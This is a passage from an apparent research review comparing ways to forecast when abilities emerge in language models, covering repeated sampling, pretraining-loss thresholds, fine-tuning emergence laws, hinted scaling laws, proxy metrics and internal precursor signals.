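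A forecast across model sizes uses small models to predict what a larger one will be able to do after training. A developer can get this forecast before paying for the large run, but it usually doesn't include the training step at which the ability will appear. A forecast within one run uses early checkpoints to predict later ones. Most behavioural methods forecast across sizes, while most mechanistic measures apply within a run. Howe's alarm, for example, gives the approximate step at which one network will acquire induction, but doesn't predict what a network ten times as large could do.

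### Repeated sampling

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, looked for success rates too low for ordinary tests to detect. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a test that allows one attempt will almost always record a failure. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.999ⁿ, so it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. With 100 attempts, the chance is less than 10%.

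Their procedure samples answers until the model has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and estimates the success rate as successes divided by attempts. One success gives only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 0.001, the first success has a 90% chance of coming between attempts 52 and 2,995, which would give estimates from 0.019 down to 0.0003. Averaging over many problems reduces the error.

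Hu and colleagues expected the success rate P to depend on the number of parameters N as

P = e^(−c·N^(−α))

where c and α are constants to fit. They fitted this to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. On a coding test they predicted 5.987%, and the model scored 5.990%. Their other three predictions were off by about 2%, 3% and 19% of the true value. The larger model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit, or about 2.6 times the training compute, so this was a short extrapolation. The method also requires problems that a model can't solve by guessing. On four-option questions, a guesser scores 25%, which hides any small improvement.

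Five of the eight unusual in-context learning tasks that Hu and colleagues tested didn't follow the formula, because performance grew faster and faster with size. They suggest that these models contain more than one circuit for the same task. Suppose one circuit succeeds with probability e^(−8·N^(−0.2)) and another with probability e^(−20/N), where N is size relative to the smallest model, and the better circuit determines the result. At sizes 1 and 2 the first circuit is better, with success rates of 0.03% and 0.09%. Extending its curve to size 10 gives 0.6%, but by then the second circuit succeeds 13.5% of the time. Measuring the small models' behaviour more precisely would hardly improve the forecast, but measuring the second circuit might.

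The evidence for this explanation is weak. Hu and colleagues didn't look for the circuits, and their two-circuit curve has twice as many constants as the original formula, so it would probably fit better even if the explanation were wrong. Still, they conclude that accurate forecasts of such abilities will require a better understanding of the mechanism, which favours looking inside.

### A threshold in pretraining loss

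A small model trained long enough can match a larger one, so size alone is a poor guide to ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues used pretraining loss as the guide instead. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Performance on eight of their 12 tests improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths word problems, models stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. The threshold was the same for the models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

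*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) later tested the same idea on a recall task. It found that models of different sizes mostly changed at the same loss, although in one setting the smallest model changed at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

A developer could use a small model to find the threshold, then use a scaling law for loss to predict which larger models will cross it. But at least one model has to cross the threshold first, so this method can't forecast an ability that no model has yet shown. The threshold also applies to only one combination of training text and tokenizer, because losses on different text aren't directly comparable.

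### Bringing an ability forward by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to estimate the threshold before any model reaches it. Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a higher pretraining loss, and therefore in a weaker model. More examples bring it forward further. They describe performance as

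performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the rate of improvement and E is the loss at which improvement starts. They then fit an "emergence law" for how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

To predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

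They fitted the law to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. The predicted thresholds were within 0.1 nats of the true ones on all four tests. They also left out the later checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method works. On a broad set of exam questions, it predicted the threshold from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 on maths word problems, but only 2.3 on grammar and 1.9 on common sense.

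An error of 0.1 nats counts as a success here, but it would be too large to predict when a jump happens within a run. Suppose the loss after t billion tokens is 1.7 + 2·t^(−0.3). It reaches 2.3 after about 55 billion tokens, 2.2 after 102 billion and 2.1 after 214 billion, so an error of 0.1 in a threshold of 2.2 would roughly halve or double the predicted token count.

Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning makes an ability appear earlier. It might speed up a change inside the model, or it might reveal something the model could already do. A mechanistic study could distinguish these possibilities, and the answer bears on whether the law will work for abilities that require many skills at once.

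### Newer forecasts from smaller runs

The methods of Hu, Du and Snell date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers have since extrapolated much further. The main advance across model sizes is to make the test easier instead of sampling more or fine-tuning. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give small models part of a worked solution, or combine their predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. Without the limits they place on the highest and lowest scores, their law is

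accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

C is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the three constants are 2, 6 and −47. A model trained with 10²⁰ operations scores 0.1% without help, too little for an ordinary test to distinguish from zero. With H = 1, it scores 27%, and a model with ten times the compute and the same help scores 73%. Scores like these, measured with help, are enough to estimate the constants. Setting H to zero then gives a predicted score of 27% for a model trained with 10²³ operations and tested without help.

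In the main experiment, a model trained with 10²³ operations had a maths score of 25.9%. A forecast based on models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations was within three percentage points of that score, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Hints also gave better forecasts than a version of repeated sampling, but van Adrichem and colleagues didn't compare hints with fine-tuning.

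The thousandfold extrapolation went far beyond what Snell and colleagues achieved, but it had several advantages. The stronger model could already solve the problems when given the solutions, and the small models' scores were averaged over three seeds. With only one seed per size, the mean error across different choices of small models rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The test was also retrospective, because the largest model existed before the forecast.

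Other recent work, by Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), predicts scores within one run. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, they give a model an expert's solution and measure, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses. Such measures can improve before the model solves any problems. They used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of a seven-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy at step 1.4 million on ten multiple-choice tests. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. However, one of the two simpler forecasts was more accurate on five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues haven't yet extrapolated accuracy on hard reasoning tests, where early scores are often no better than chance.

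*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fitted formula with a neural network that learns from other models' training histories. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. Researchers still disagree about how much one can learn from small models. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues in which only a minority of scaling laws for task performance extrapolated reliably. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, finds that with rigorous tuning, scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters, though it advises care in extrapolating them.

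### Answers inside the network before the model can give them

If a network contains the answer before it can produce it, looking inside should reveal a coming ability earlier than any test of behaviour. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. On all eight tasks and at every model size, a probe could extract correct answers at checkpoints where the model couldn't yet give them. But a probe can learn part of the task itself, so its success doesn't prove that the network is about to acquire the ability.

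*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) tested a probe on a 30-million-parameter network. The probe identified the future answer 5.6% of the time before the network could give it, compared with 2.5% for uniform guessing. A stricter baseline that used only how common each answer was reached 4.8%, so most of the apparent early knowledge may have been of answer frequencies.

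In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026; not the Liu and colleagues who studied grokking) used internal measurements to predict learning curves in models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each of 91 simple tasks, they averaged the model's internal activity over prompts it answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves. For a combined task, such as changing a verb to its "-ing" form and putting it in capitals, they predicted the whole curve from the curves of similar tasks. The predictions explained 68–84% of the variation on average, depending on the model.

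This isn't yet a forecast, because the prediction for each training step uses the other tasks' accuracy at that same step. The internal averages also require correct answers, which a model can't give before it has the ability. A behavioural result from the same study may be more useful for warning. Different models learned tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and usually learned combined tasks after their components. A developer could therefore watch for the tasks that models normally learn just before the one of concern.

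### What each method needs

| Method | Known circuit? | Other models or runs | Test material | Dense checkpoints? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor head | yes | earlier runs with and without the ability | a test of the ability, for calibration | yes |
| Learning coefficient | no | earlier runs, to set an alarm | none to detect a change | yes |
| Repeated sampling | no | several smaller models | problems that guessing can't solve | no |
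| Loss threshold | no | a model that has crossed it | a test of the ability | enough to locate the threshold |
| Emergence law | no | one smaller model | a test and fine-tuning examples | several |
| Hinted scaling law | no | several smaller models, preferably with several seeds | problems with worked solutions | no |
| Proxy metric | no | none | a test and expert solutions | early ones |

Finding a circuit is the hardest of these requirements to meet, since it can take a research project of its own. The behavioural methods use a test instead of a circuit, and developers already have tests for many abilities. But these methods can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to test for.

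Measuring false alarms for the behavioural methods also requires runs where the ability never appears, but Snell and colleagues validated their law on four abilities that all appeared. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded cases where every model scored zero from their main results because they considered the prediction trivial, but these cases are the most likely to expose false alarms.

The two approaches also fail under different conditions. Extrapolating from behaviour is likely to fail when a new mechanism takes over in larger models, or when the developer changes the training data or method. A circuit-based alarm is likely to fail when the network uses the same component for another purpose, as happened in Howe's language with two-token dependence, or when the network acquires the ability through a different circuit.

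### Direct comparisons

Howe provides the clearest comparison of internal and behavioural signals for the same event. The previous-token head gave about 20 times as much warning as the best rule based on training loss. Repeated sampling would probably not have matched it. Howe's copying measure used the model's probabilities directly, so it could already detect improvements too small to produce a correct answer, but those improvements were almost unrelated to when induction appeared.

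*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports a similar advantage in language models, with constants fixed before the researchers measured any of the held-out models. Using a precursor head, they predicted when an ability would appear with an error of 8.7%, while the ability's own curve was still almost flat. Predictions from 200 randomly chosen heads had an error of 42.5%, no better than guessing. The comparison with random heads shows that the choice of head matters, but a flat curve is a weak baseline for behavioural forecasting.

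No study has yet compared a precursor with hints, fine-tuning or expert solutions in forecasting the same event. These methods should be harder to beat than extrapolation from ordinary scores, because they can reveal progress while those scores are still flat. Hints would be a practical first test, since researchers could apply them to successive checkpoints of one run and compare the resulting forecast date with the one from the precursor.
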